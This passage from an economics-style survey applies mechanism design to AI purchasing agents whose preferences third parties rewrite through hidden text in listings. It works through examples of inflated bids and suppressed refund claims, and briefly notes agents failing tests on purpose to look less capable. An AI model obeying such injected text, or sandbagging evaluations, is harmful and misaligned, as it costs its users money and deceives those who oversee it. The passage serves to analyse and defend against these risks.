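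The principle does hold for sequential equilibrium under pure adverse selection, where agents only report and the mediator chooses the allocation. Because agents take no actions, the designer never has to persuade one to carry out a punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that researchers on dynamic mechanisms often study only direct ones "without quite claiming that this is without loss of generality". Their result justifies this practice for finite mechanisms that only collect reports. The principle also holds with a single agent. A designer should be more careful when several agents both report and act, especially if the design relies on some of them to punish an agent whose preferences have been rewritten.

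### When a rewrite counts as a signal

These multistage models can handle a rewrite only if it is one of the modelled signals. The designer would have to list every possible rewrite in advance and know its probability after each history, and the participant's payoff function would have to assign a value to every history that contains a rewrite. The agent could then report "my client now wants to win at any cost" like any other news, and the designer could give it an incentive to report this honestly. This can work for changes that follow a known transition law, but not for hidden text that a seller writes after studying the rules.

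Even a listed rewrite is hard to represent in the model, because each participant has one payoff function for the whole game. If that function ranks outcomes after a rewrite by the third party's standard, the agent will already accept that standard when it plans in the first round, though the user never accepts it. If the function applies the user's standard throughout, it doesn't describe what the agent does after the rewrite.

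Sugaya and Wolitzky's model also assumes that participants communicate only with the mediator. Hidden text in a listing breaks this assumption because it is a direct message from the seller to a bidder's agent. A designer can't treat rewrites as the tiny mistakes in sequential equilibrium either, which are used to determine what participants believe after a surprise. The probabilities of those mistakes shrink to zero, while an attacker might succeed in one auction out of twenty.

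Recovery raises a further problem because the multistage version requires honesty and obedience only from participants who have not lied before. Suppose a rewritten agent misreports in the second round, and its user restores it before the third. Since the restored agent has already made a false report, the principle doesn't guarantee that honesty is its best choice from then on. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a variant by Townsend in which participants report their entire history every round, so they can confess earlier lies. They find that this doesn't enlarge the set of achievable outcomes, but that result concerns participants with stable preferences, who have no reason to lie in equilibrium and therefore nothing to confess. A restored agent does have a false report to correct, so the extra reports could be useful in practice.

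### A framework built for AI agents

In their framework for AI agents, Bergemann and colleagues let each type imitate only some of the others, a restriction that the textbook lacks. A capable agent can seem less capable by failing tests on purpose, but a weak agent can't pass tests that are beyond it. A "report" can be any behaviour that the designer uses to set later terms, such as a test score, an interview, a proposed action awaiting approval or a record from a trial period.

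After the report, the mechanism recommends a plan, which specifies an action for each signal the agent might later receive. It also sets a reward *r* that depends on the report, the action and the state of the world *θ*. If we leave out random recommendations, the incentive constraint is

E[*u*ₜ(*a*ₜ(*s*), *θ*) + *r*(*t*, *a*ₜ(*s*), *θ*)] ≥ E[*u*ₜ(*d*(*s*), *θ*) + *r*(*t′*, *d*(*s*), *θ*)]

Here *u*ₜ is the payoff function of the true type *t*, *a*ₜ is the plan recommended to that type, and *s* is the signal. The left side is the agent's average payoff from reporting honestly and following the recommended plan. The right side is its payoff from claiming to be *t′* and then following any plan *d* it can carry out. The constraint must hold for every type *t*, every *t′* that *t* can imitate and every such *d*, so it also rules out double deviations.

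The revelation result is that these direct mechanisms achieve exactly what all mechanisms with one round of communication can achieve. In the proof, a direct mechanism simulates the original mechanism's reply and recommends the plan that the agent would have followed after it. The proof also requires that an agent able to imitate type *t′* can send the messages available to *t′*. Otherwise, a lie in the direct mechanism might have no counterpart in the original.

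The same payoff function *u*ₜ appears on both sides of the constraint, and the agent knows *t* before it reports. If a third party replaces *u*ₜ with another function after the report, the agent chooses the plan that maximises the new function plus the reward for the old report. The constraint doesn't cover that choice. As in the lease, the constraint for the new type compares disobedience with an honest report that the agent can no longer make.

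Bergemann and colleagues also give a test that an auditor could run. If the designer fixes which action each type should take after each signal, and rewards don't depend on the state, a linear program can determine fairly quickly whether any set of rewards would support those actions. Adding rewritten preferences to the program's list of types covers only rewrites that happen before the report, because the program treats every type on the list as known to the agent from the start.

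They acknowledge these limits, treating their results as conditional on the prompt and describing the framework as "ultimately static". It can formally include an agent's actions over a long task, because the designer can treat the whole sequence as one choice. But a single payoff function then ranks entire sequences, so the agent's preferences can't change halfway through. They call for a more serious treatment of dynamic mechanisms.

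### A bias that changes after the report

Their simplest model lets us calculate the damage. The state *θ*, which could be the right size for an order, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human wants the action *a* to equal the state and loses (*a* − *θ*)². The agent wants *a* to equal *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

In one application, a weaker but trusted monitor learns the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, and then sets the agent's reward to correct it. The monitor is needed because the agent wouldn't report the bias voluntarily. With a bias of 0.3, the agent would expect a payoff of −0.39 if it reported honestly and received the correcting reward, and 0 if it claimed to have no bias.

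Suppose an unbiased monitor reports a bias of 0.3. The agent then receives the reward −2(0.3)*a*, a charge of 0.6 for each unit of action. It maximises

−(*a* − *θ* − *b*)² − 0.6*a*

and its best action is *θ* + *b* − 0.3. When *b* is 0.3, this equals the state exactly and the human loses nothing.

A third party now raises the bias to 1.0. The reward still subtracts 0.3, so the agent acts at *θ* + 0.7 and the human's loss is 0.7² = 0.49. If the designer had also limited actions to the range from 0 to 1, the agent would act at *θ* + 0.7 when the state was below 0.3, and at 1 otherwise. The expected loss would fall to about 0.26. Without a rewrite, the limit does not add to the human's loss, because the right action always lies inside the range.

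| Bias after the report | Loss with the reward alone | Loss with the reward and the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no rewrite) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 2.89 | 0.33 |
| 10.0 | 94.09 | 0.33 |

The reward cancels the bias that the monitor reported, but a third party can always install a larger bias. The limit applies whatever the agent's preferences are, so even an agent ordered to pick the worst permitted action every time would cause an expected loss of only about 0.58. Bergemann and colleagues represent a prohibition as a reward of minus infinity, which no finite preference can outweigh. In a real system, software outside the agent has to enforce the prohibition, as with the spending cap.

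A stricter prohibition lowers the worst-case loss further but raises the loss in ordinary use. If the designer permits only the action ½, the expected loss is about 0.083 whatever the agent's preferences. This is better than combining the reward and the limit only if the designer expects the rewrite to a bias of 1.0 in about a third of cases or more.

Some devices that improve honesty make rewriting an agent's preferences more harmful. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a biased monitor that might misstate the agent's bias. Their menu of rewards permits actions from 0 to 1 and two extreme actions outside that range. If the monitor misstates the bias, the agent will sometimes prefer an extreme action. The monitor dislikes those actions so much that it reports honestly.

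But an agent rewritten after an honest report has the same incentives as one whose bias the monitor understated. If the upper extreme action is 1.8, an agent whose bias rises from 0.3 to 1.0 takes it whenever the state is above 0.3. The expected loss is about 1.10, more than twice the loss under the plain reward. The menu's benefit is small by comparison. At that setting, it works for monitors with a bias below about 0.18, and such a monitor would cause the human a loss of at most about 0.03 if it were free to choose the reward.

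Permissions based on test results can also go out of date. In another application, more capable agents are less biased, so the designer gives a higher spending or action limit to agents that pass harder tests. For one pattern of bias that Bergemann and colleagues plot, the most capable agent has a bias of 0.1 and gets a limit of 0.9, with an expected loss of about 0.01. If a third party raises the agent's bias to 0.5 after the test, the result is still good evidence of its capability but no longer of its bias. The agent keeps its limit, and the expected loss rises to about 0.14.

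Prohibiting actions after agents report doesn't protect the reports. Bergemann and colleagues describe a scheme for two agents, each of a high or low type, that prohibits every action except the intended one once the reports are in, so a later rewrite changes nothing. However, the scheme obtains honest reports by scoring each agent's report against the other's, so an agent's incentive to be honest depends on its beliefs about the other. A high-type agent ordinarily thinks the other is high with probability 2/3, and expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. If a message planted before it reports convinces it that the other is certainly high, it expects 7/9 from honesty and 1 from lying, so it lies.

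### The third party as a second principal

A designer could also model the third party as another player. Economists call someone who sets terms for an agent a principal, and they call it common agency when several principals deal with the same agent. The designer would be one principal, and the other would be the third party, which offers terms of its own, such as a commission for placing a high bid.

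Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, give three reasons why the simple revelation principle fails in these games. The agent may use its messages to coordinate the principals' random choices, which it can't do by reporting only its type, although this problem is easy to fix. One principal may want the agent to lie to the other, so an equilibrium with honest reports may not exist. And options that the agent never uses may still deter a principal from changing its offer, but the usual proof removes all unused options.

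They illustrate the problem of unused options with a game in which each principal controls one decision, X, Y or Z. The cells give the payoffs of the designer, the third party and the agent, in that order.

| | Third party: X | Third party: Y | Third party: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: X | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Designer: Y | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Designer: Z | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

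The agent has only one possible type, so in a direct mechanism it has nothing to report and each principal picks a decision. If both choose Y, everyone gets 1, but this isn't stable because the third party does better by switching to X, which gives it 2 and the designer 0. If both choose Z, everyone gets 0, and this is stable.

Suppose each principal now offers a menu containing Y and Z, and the agent chooses from each. The agent takes Y from both menus, and everyone gets 1. If the third party offered X instead, the agent would take Z from the designer's menu, because that gives the agent 10 instead of 2. The third party would then get −1, so it doesn't offer X. The agent never chooses Z in equilibrium, but if the designer removed Z as redundant, the equilibrium would fail because nothing would deter the third party from offering X.

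One way to rescue the principle is to let the agent report more. In *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, Epstein and Peters (1996) constructed a set of mechanisms general enough to contain any specific model of competition between principals. The agent's type then includes what it knows about the other principals' offers. Peters shows why this matters with an everyday example in *Competing Mechanisms*. Amazon offered him a computer warranty for $77.99 and, when he clicked past it, a similar plan for $56.99. He had clicked because he had seen the pricing method before, so the seller learned something about the market but nothing about how much he valued a warranty.

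Reports of this kind become complicated because one principal's offer may depend on the other's, which may depend on the first, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters showed that a suitably defined type can describe the whole sequence, but Peters considers the necessary messages too complicated to use.

Principals can avoid these messages by offering menus. Under Martimort and Stole's delegation principle, any equilibrium outcome reached with any system of messages can also arise when the principals just offer menus. A designer can still use the ordinary revelation principle to work out its best response to a given set of rival menus, if it keeps track of the unused options. Peters (1999) also found, in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, that equilibrium outcomes with menus can survive when principals gain access to other kinds of mechanism.

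Peters notes in his survey that this restores a workable method only for a single agent, so it doesn't cover an auction with several bidders. The theory for many agents is still changing. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that principals can support additional outcomes by privately telling different agents different things about how their mechanisms work. Standard mechanisms can't reproduce these outcomes, so an analysis limited to standard mechanisms may miss some of what a third party could achieve.

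Common agency is a good model of bribes, which leave the agent's payoffs in the table unchanged, but not of injected instructions, which change them. Suppose the third party offers X and also rewrites the agent's preferences so that it values the designer's Y together with X at 12 instead of 2. The agent now takes Y from the designer's menu, since 12 is more than the 10 it would get from Z. The third party gets 2 and the designer gets 0, although the menu hasn't changed. Peters warns that the techniques of mechanism design "don't work at all when buyers' types are endogenous", that is, when those types depend on what happens in the market. He had market information in mind, but the warning applies even more strongly when a third party chooses the agent's preferences after studying the rules.

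In an auction, the counterpart of option Z might be a button that lets an agent report an outside bribe and collect a larger reward. A third party who expects an agent to press the button has little reason to offer a bribe. An agent whose preferences have been rewritten may no longer want the reward, so the designer should also give the button to the user, or to monitoring software that doesn't read the seller's text.

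## Modelling the rewrite as a changing type

Models of changing types assume that types change with probabilities the designer knows, and some rewrites nearly fit that assumption. Spam aimed at every shopping agent on the web might succeed in roughly the same share of purchases each month, and its writer probably had no particular auction in mind. A designer could model such a rewrite as an ordinary change of type, then calculate the harm it does and how to adjust the rules.

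### Reporting again each period

Dynamic mechanism design studies mechanisms that run for several periods while the participants' private information changes. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, give gym memberships and mobile phone contracts as everyday examples. A customer knows how much she wants the service now but not how much she will want it next year, and the provider has to write a contract that covers both periods. In each period, every participant learns its current type and reports it, and the mechanism then sets an allocation and payments.

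A transition law gives the probability of each possible type in the next period. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, these probabilities depend only on the participant's current type and the current allocation. A process in which only the current state matters is a Markov process. The allocation can affect the next type because people learn by using things. For example, a firm that leases a machine for a month finds out how well the machine suits its work.

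Honest reporting has to be the agent's best choice in every period, even compared with plans that combine a lie now with a matching lie later. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, point out that this is easier to achieve when the agent reports in stages. It must then make each report before it learns what comes next, so it has fewer ways to cheat than an agent who learns everything first and reports it all at once.

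### How long today's type matters

Private information is valuable to whoever has it. In the second-price auction for the machine, if firm A's value rises from 10 to 11, its gain rises from 2 to 3. When a mechanism runs for several periods, a higher value today also tends to mean higher values later, so the advantage is larger. Pavan and colleagues measure it with an envelope formula, which any incentive-compatible mechanism of this kind must satisfy:

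d*V*ₛ / d*v*ₛ = E[ Σ *I*(*s*, *t*) × ∂*U*/∂*v*ₜ ]

Here *v*ₛ is the participant's type in period *s*, and *V*ₛ is its expected total payoff if it is honest. The sum covers every period *t* from *s* onward. The last term is how much the participant gains from a slightly higher type in period *t*, given what the mechanism allocates to it. *I*(*s*, *t*) is the impulse response, the effect of a small change in the type in period *s* on the type in period *t*.

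Suppose an hour of machine time is worth *v*ₜ to a firm in month *t*, and each month's value is 0.9 times the previous month's plus a random shock. If the value is $1 higher today, it will be about $0.59 (0.9⁵) higher five months from now. This effect doesn't depend on the size of the shocks, which is why Pavan and colleagues prefer to call it an "impulse response" rather than use the older term, "informativeness". If next month's value is today's value plus noise, the impulse response is 1 even when the noise is so large that today's value is a poor guide to next month's.

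Now suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that an unrelated type permanently replaces the firm's type. Today's extra $1 still matters after five months only if no replacement has happened, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The average impulse response therefore falls from 0.59 to 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35. A change that only adds a fixed amount to the type would leave the response at 0.59, because it wouldn't affect the difference between two firms whose values started $1 apart.

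The impulse response affects what the designer should charge. Suppose the seller fixes a firm's monthly hours for six months based on its first report, granting one hour for each dollar of reported hourly value, so a firm that reports $10 an hour gets 10 hours a month. If a firm's value is $1 higher today, it can expect each hour per month to be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = $4.69 more over the six months. If the shocks average zero, the seller makes honest reporting optimal for the firm by charging it a total of 4.69 × *r*²/2 when it reports *r*. A firm with a value of $10 then pays $234 for hours it expects to be worth $469.

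The 10% chance of replacement lowers the sum from 4.69 to 3.78. If replacement types also average zero, a $10 firm facing the old charges would do best to report about $8.10. The seller can make truthful reporting the firm's best choice again by using 3.78 in the formula for the charge.

That correction is right if the firm's business may change, for instance because it could lose the client that needs the machine. But if a third party rewrites only the firm's agent, the original charges were correct, because the firm's own value still follows the original law and the agent has no decisions left to make once the hours are fixed. The right charges for the same 10% therefore depend on whose preferences count.

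The replacement rate also affects how a revenue-maximising seller treats later periods. Such a seller deliberately sells some buyers less than the efficient amount, to stop others from imitating them. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that for most processes what a buyer knew when signing is a poor predictor of the buyer's value much later, so the reason to hold back sales fades and the allocation approaches the efficient one. Replacement makes that reason fade faster, so a seller who mistakes rewritten agents for buyers whose needs have changed will stop holding back too early.

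The formula also requires that a small change in the current type has only a small effect on later types. Random replacement meets this requirement if it is equally likely for everyone. The requirement fails if a third party attacks only the agents of firms with values above $9, because a firm at $9.01 then has a very different future from a firm at $8.99.

### Restored agents

The general revelation principle doesn't cover an agent whose user restores it after a false report, but the Markov assumption extends the principle to this case. Pavan and colleagues show that, in a Markov environment, a participant's incentives depend on its current type and its past reports, but not on its past types. An agent that falsely reported 50 last month and now has a value of 8 therefore has the same incentives as one that honestly reported 50 and whose value has since dropped to 8. If honesty is best for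 the second agent, it is also best for the first.

This holds only if the mechanism makes honesty optimal after every honest history, including those the designer considers practically impossible. A rule that Pavan and colleagues use as a counterexample on a different point shows the danger. A buyer whose value never changes reports it twice, and gets the item at a price of 0.5 only if the two reports match and are at least 0.5. Suppose a third party makes the buyer's agent report 0.9 when the true value is 0.8, and the user then restores the agent. If the agent now reports 0.8, it gets nothing. If it repeats the false 0.9, it gets the item for 0.5 and gains 0.3. A designer might add a consistency check like this to protect against rewrites, but it would give restored agents a reason to lie.

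### Two efficient mechanisms

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the VCG rule to types that change. A participant's marginal contribution is the total value everyone can expect with the participant present, minus the total with the participant absent. The mechanism sets payments so that each participant's net gain in every period equals that period's share of its marginal contribution.

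Bergemann and Välimäki's later survey describes an auction in which it can be worth waiting for one bidder's information. Suppose the machine is worth 5 to firm D (all values are in thousands of dollars). Firm E has a 50% chance of winning a contract and will learn the result next month. The machine will be worth 10 to E if it has won and 0 if not. A sale next month is worth 10% less than the same sale today. Selling now yields an expected 5, whichever firm gets the machine. Waiting yields 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 5) = 6.75, so the mechanism delays the sale.

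Each firm pays 0.5 in the first month because, without that firm, the other could have had the machine at once, which is worth 5, instead of waiting for an expected 4.5. In the second month, E gets the machine and pays 5 if its news is good; otherwise D gets it and pays nothing. Each firm's expected gain is 1.75, the amount its presence adds to the total.

In this mechanism, it is in each participant's interest to report honestly and stay in, whatever has happened so far. Pavan notes in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that this is true whatever a participant believes about the others' past and current types, as long as it expects them to report honestly. A planted rumour about D's current value therefore gives E's agent no reason to misreport. But the guarantee is weaker than in a single sealed auction, because over several periods a rewritten rival might base its later bids on what the agent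 reports now.

Suppose E's news is bad and a third party makes E's agent report 10 anyway. E's user pays 5 for a machine it can't use, D misses out on a gain of 5, and the seller collects 5 it would not otherwise have received. The seller therefore has a motive to arrange the rewrite.

Writing this possibility into the transition law does not remove the problem. If the rewrite happens in 20% of the cases where the news is bad, the probability of a report of 10 rises from 50% to 60%. The mechanism treats every such report as a genuine value, so its estimate of the welfare from waiting rises from 6.75 to 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) = 7.2. The firms' actual welfare from waiting falls from 6.75 to 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) = 6.3.

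Athey and Segal's 2013 mechanism pays each participant according to how that participant's new information changes the others' expected payoffs. Pavan explains that payments among the participants add up to zero in every period, which the dynamic pivot mechanism doesn't guarantee. But the Athey-Segal mechanism may not give participants a reason to stay.

In the example, suppose D reports its value of 5 in the first month and everyone knows E's odds. Before E reports its news, D has an even chance of getting a machine worth 5, so it can expect 2.5. If E reports 10, it gets the machine and pays D 2.5. If E reports 0, D gets the machine and pays E 2.5. D ends up with 2.5 in both cases. Reporting 10 instead of 0 leaves E with 5 less in payments, which is exactly the value D loses by not getting the machine, so E wants to report honestly.

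If a third party now makes E's agent report 10 when the machine is worthless to E, E's user still loses 5, paying 2.5 instead of receiving 2.5. But D is no worse off, and no seller collects the money, so a balanced budget at least removes the seller's motive in this case.

However, it can give other participants a new reason to lie, even if their own agents haven't been rewritten. The payment from E to D averages zero when E's reports follow the transition law, whatever D has claimed about its own value. If rewrites make E more likely to report 10, raising that probability to 60%, and the designer doesn't know it, the average is no longer zero. D can exploit this by claiming that its value is 8, which makes the payment 4 in either direction without changing who gets the machine or when. D's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (5 − 4) = 2.8.

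### Refundable tickets

These two mechanisms treat whatever an agent wants after a rewrite as a genuine preference. A designer can instead use the transition law only to predict the agent's behavior, and judge the result by the user's preferences. Refund contracts are a simple setting for this approach.

In *Sequential Screening*, Courty and Li (2000) study a seller whose customers sign a contract knowing only how likely they are to value the product highly, and learn their actual value later. A refund contract sets a price paid in advance and a refund for customers who decide not to use the product. Customers reveal information twice, first by choosing a contract and then by using the product or taking the refund.

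Their 1998 working version gives an example with plane tickets. Half the potential buyers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600 for certain. The others are business travellers, who value it at $1,000 or at nothing, with equal probability. Flying an extra passenger costs almost nothing. A seller who waits until everyone knows their value charges $600. The seller could instead offer two contracts in advance, a $600 ticket without a refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Leisure travellers take the first and business travellers the second.

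Courty and Li put the menu's profit at almost $800 per traveller, up from $600. These figures would be right if half of the people who actually fly were business travellers. But they state that half of the potential buyers are in each group, and half of the business travellers claim a refund, so the menu raises profit per potential buyer from $450 to $550, which is still clearly better than waiting.

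The effect of a rewrite is easier to see in a version of the example with more varied values. All amounts are in hundreds of dollars. A third of the travellers have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The rest have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Flying a passenger costs 1. If the seller waits until travellers know their values, the best price is 2 and the profit is 0.33 per traveller.

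The seller does better with a menu of two tickets, one at 1.50 with no refund and one at 1.75 with a refund of 1. Travellers in the first group value the trip at 1.50 on average and never at less than 1, so they have no use for the refund and buy the cheaper ticket. Those in the second group claim the refund half the time and otherwise take a trip worth 2.50 on average. The refundable ticket is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 2.50 = 1.75 to them, exactly its price. (This assumes that travellers who are indifferent between two choices do what the seller intends.) The seller earns 0.50 from each traveller in the first group and 0.75 from each in the second, an average of 0.67.

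The second group's agents buy the ticket and later decide whether to return it. *Deterministic Refund Mechanisms* (Alaei, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as is usual in this literature, that the buyer returns the product whenever its value turns out to be below the refund. Suppose a third party rewrites a fraction *q* of the agents after the purchase so that they never claim a refund, perhaps just by sending them a notice that refunds have closed.

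The rewrite matters only when the trip is worth less than 1, which happens half the time. The traveller then keeps a ticket worth 0.50 on average instead of getting 1 back. The expected loss is *q* × ½ × 0.50 = *q*/4, or 0.025 if *q* is 0.1.

That loss is only 0.025 per traveller, but the refundable ticket was worth exactly its price before, so now it is worth slightly less. If travellers in the second group foresee the rewrite, they buy the ticket without a refund instead, which on average is worth the 1.50 it costs. The seller's profit then falls by a quarter, to 0.50 per traveller.

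The seller can fix the menu by cutting the price of the refundable ticket to 1.75 − *q*/4, or 1.725 when *q* is 0.1. The second group is then willing to buy it, as before. The first group still prefers the cheaper ticket, because it would pay 0.225 more for a refund it never uses. Average profit is 0.65, which recovers most of the lost profit. The remaining loss is waste, because some passengers now take trips that are worth less to them than the cost of flying them.

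Cutting the price by the expected loss does not always work. In the 1998 example, a 10% chance of never claiming the refund costs business travellers $50 on average, so the seller might cut their price from $1,000 to $950 and keep the refund at $1,000. A leisure traveller could then buy the refundable ticket just to return it. Even with a 10% chance of failing to claim the refund and keeping a trip worth $600 to them, they would get back $960 on average for $950. The seller has to lower the refund too. A price of $770 with a refund of $600 would keep the two groups buying different tickets. An auditor should therefore check a repaired menu against every group of users, including those whom the rewrite doesn't affect.

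### Rewrites that users do not foresee

The repair works because travellers know about the rewrite and refuse to overpay. If they don't foresee it, they keep buying the refundable ticket at 1.75. With *q* at 0.1, each traveller in the second group then loses 0.025 on average, while the seller's profit stays at 0.67 and the sales figures show no sign of a problem.

The seller could also exploit the travellers' mistake by doubling the refund to 2 and raising the price to 2.25. A traveller who expects to claim the refund whenever the trip is worth less than 2 would find this as good as the old contract, because the expected benefit, ½ × 2 + ½ × 2.50 = 2.25, equals the price. But each unclaimed refund now costs the traveller 1.50 on average instead of 0.50, while the seller saves 2 and spends 1 to fly the passenger.

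| Second group | Contract it buys | Its average gain | Seller's profit per traveller, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.75, refund of 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Foresees rewrites, menu unchanged | 1.50, no refund | 0 | 0.50 |
| Foresees rewrites, price cut | 1.725, refund of 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't foresee, menu unchanged | 1.75, refund of 1 | −0.025 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't foresee, refund doubled | 2.25, refund of 2 | −0.075 | 0.70 |

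*All rows with rewrites assume that q is 0.1.*

Eliaz and Spiegler's *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (2006) analyses this kind of exploitation for people whose tastes will change. Customers in their model differ in how well they foresee the change, and the seller profits more from those who foresee it less. In effect, the seller sells them a bet that their tastes will stay the same. The doubled refund is the same kind of bet, because it pays off only if the agent still acts for the traveller when it is time to return the ticket.

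Users of AI agents are likely to differ in the same way. A large company may test its purchasing agent against hidden text and know roughly how often it fails, while most individuals wouldn't know. A designer who wants to protect both can't rely on users to avoid bad contracts. The designer could publish the estimated rewrite rate, or limit how much a user loses when an agent fails to act. In the ticket example, the seller could automatically refund anyone who doesn't board the plane, so users would get the refund even if their agents never filed a claim.

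### How an attacker breaks the assumptions

The repaired ticket menu depends on the seller knowing *q*. More generally, Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows the transition law from the start, and Alaei and colleagues assume that buyer and seller share the same model of the buyer's value. Spam sent without regard to the mechanism may have a stable success rate that a designer can measure. But an attacker who reads the rules can choose when to strike and try harder as the stakes rise, so the past success rate is a poor guide to the next auction.

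Overestimating *q* also reduces the seller's profit less than underestimating it. If the seller assumes that *q* is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, it charges 1.675 for the refundable ticket and earns 0.62 per traveller instead of 0.65. If it assumes 0.1 when *q* is really 0.3, and travellers know the true rate, they leave the refund contract and profit falls to 0.50 instead of 0.62. The seller should therefore err on the high side. But to be safe against every possible rate, it would have to cut the price to 1.50, which also yields a profit of 0.50, so a designer who knows nothing about the rate gains nothing from the menu.

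Pavan and colleagues, like Bergemann and Välimäki, also assume that each participant's type changes independently of the others', apart from the effect of allocations. Independence is implausible when several agents run on the same model and read the same listing. In the second-price auction where the machine is worth 10 to A, 8 to B and 6 to C, suppose hidden text has a 10% chance of making A's agent bid 50 and the same chance of making B's agent do so. If the two outcomes are independent, both agents bid 50 in 1% of auctions, and one of them, chosen at random, wins and pays 50, losing 41 on average. In another 9%, only B's agent bids 50, and B loses 2. Across all auctions, the winner's average loss is about 0.6, or $600. If the text always works on both agents or on neither, both bid 50 in 10% of auctions, and the average loss is 4.1, almost seven times as much. An auditor who tests one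 agent at a time would measure 10% in both cases and miss the difference.

In the standard models, types change by chance, but a third party who rewrites an agent's preferences usually has a stake in the outcome. With a refund of 2 in the ticket example, the seller earns an extra 1 whenever an agent fails to claim, so it has a reason to prevent claims. With a refund of 1, which equals the cost of flying a passenger, it gains nothing from an unclaimed refund. Courty and Li show that when there are two groups of travellers, the optimal refund for the group with higher or more uncertain values equals the cost of the seat. Their reason has nothing to do with rewrites, but an auditor can use the result to treat a refund well above the seller's cost as a warning sign, at least if the seller can reach the buyers' agents.

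If the designer compensates users after a rewrite, a user who regrets a purchase can falsely claim that someone tampered with their agent, and users have less reason to protect their agents. The price cut avoids both problems. Every buyer of the refundable ticket gets it without having to prove anything, and a traveller who protects their agent keeps the discount and avoids the loss from a rewrite.

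Finally, the models give new preferences as much weight as the old ones, even if a third party installed them. If the designer knows how often this happens, it can treat a report as imperfect evidence of what the user wants. In the example with firms D and E, where a third party turns 20% of bad news into a report of 10, five out of six reports of 10 are genuine. When E's agent reports 10, the machine is therefore worth 8.3 on average to E's user. It is worth only 5 to D, so the designer should still sell to E. If it were worth 9 to D, the designer should sell to D instead, even though E's agent reported a higher value.

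## Bounding the damage when the rewrite follows no known pattern

A designer who doesn't know how often third parties rewrite agents' preferences, or what preferences they install, can't write down a transition law. The designer can instead assume a limit, either on how far a rewrite moves one agent's preferences or on how many agents it affects, and design the mechanism for the worst rewrite within that limit. This requires no probabilities, but the mechanism's guarantee fails if the assumed limit is too low.

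### Rewrites of limited size

Suppose a rewrite changes the value an agent puts on each outcome by at most *b*. An agent's incentive margin is how much better off it is reporting honestly than telling its best lie. The rewrite can make the honest result look worse by at most *b* and the result of a lie look better by at most *b*, so it can reduce the margin by at most 2*b*. If the margin was above 2*b* before the rewrite, the agent still makes the report its user would want.

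When the seller offers the machine to firm A at a posted price of 7 (in thousands of dollars, as before), A gains 3 by accepting and nothing by declining. The margin is therefore 3, and no rewrite with *b* below 1.5 can make the agent decline. With *b* at 1.6, a third party could lower the agent's value for the machine from 10 to 8.4 and convince it that declining is worth 1.6. The agent would then decline, because accepting would seem to gain only 1.4.

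The sealed second-price auction has no margin that a designer can count on. If firm B bids 8, A gives up 2 by losing, but if B bids 9.90, A gives up only 0.10, and a very small rewrite can change the winner. However, a small rewrite also does little harm to the agent's own user. In the earlier notation, reporting the user's valuation *v* leads to outcome *a* at price *p*, and reporting the rewritten *w* leads to *a′* at *p′*. The agent prefers the second result according to *w*, and *w* is never more than *b* away from *v*, so

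[*v*(*a*) − *p*] − [*v*(*a′*) − *p′*] ≤ 2*b*

The left side is the user's loss. The limit holds in any dominant-strategy mechanism if the other reports stay the same. In a single-item auction where the rewrite changes only the value of winning, the limit is *b*. For example, if the rewrite makes B's agent value the machine at 11 instead of 8, the agent outbids A and pays 10, so B loses 2, within the limit of 3.

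An attacker has no reason to keep *b* small. If an agent values the machine at 50 instead of 8, *b* is 42, and a loss limit of 42 hardly protects the user. A useful limit therefore has to come from outside the agent. Software could reject any bid more than 1 away from a figure that the user entered in advance. In a second-price auction, this would limit the user's loss to 1, whatever the agent wants.

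### Agents with nothing at stake

Some mechanisms have a margin of zero. Mezzetti proposed one in 2004 for settings where each participant's value depends partly on what the others know. Participants report their information, and the designer chooses an outcome. They then see what the outcome is worth to them and report that value. Each participant's payment depends on the others' second reports, which gives everyone a reason to care about the total value. But an agent's own second report affects only the others' payments, so the agent is indifferent between honesty and any lie.

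Suppose firm A receives the machine and finds it is worth $10,000, and the rules pay firm B whatever value A reports, minus a fixed charge. If hidden text makes A's agent value reporting zero at one cent, the agent reports zero and B loses $10,000. The 2*b* limit doesn't protect B because it covers only the rewritten agent's own user.

Nath and co-authors removed the indifference by penalising an agent whose second report disagrees with the value implied by the first-stage reports. If the penalty is the square of the discrepancy, A pays 100 for reporting 0 instead of 10, so a preference worth one cent has almost no effect. If a third party makes A enjoy overstating the value, at a rate of 0.2 per unit, A overstates it by only 0.1. A smaller rewrite therefore does less harm to B.

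But the penalty works only if the first-stage reports are right. Suppose a third party rewrites B's agent at that stage, and its false report implies that the machine is worth only 6 to A. If A honestly reports 10, it pays a penalty of 16. A does better by repeating the false 6, so the designer never learns about the mistake.

### A limit on the number of rewritten agents

A designer who can't limit what a third party installs may still be confident that few agents are affected. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) studies mechanisms in which up to *k* of the *n* participants are faulty, meaning that they fail to act in their own interest. The designer and the other participants know *k*, but not which participants are faulty, how many actually are, or what they will do. Eliaz had human mistakes in mind but notes that a faulty participant could also be malicious.

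In a *k*-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each participant has a recommended action *h* that satisfies

*u*(*h*, *H*, *F*) ≥ *u*(*d*, *H*, *F*)

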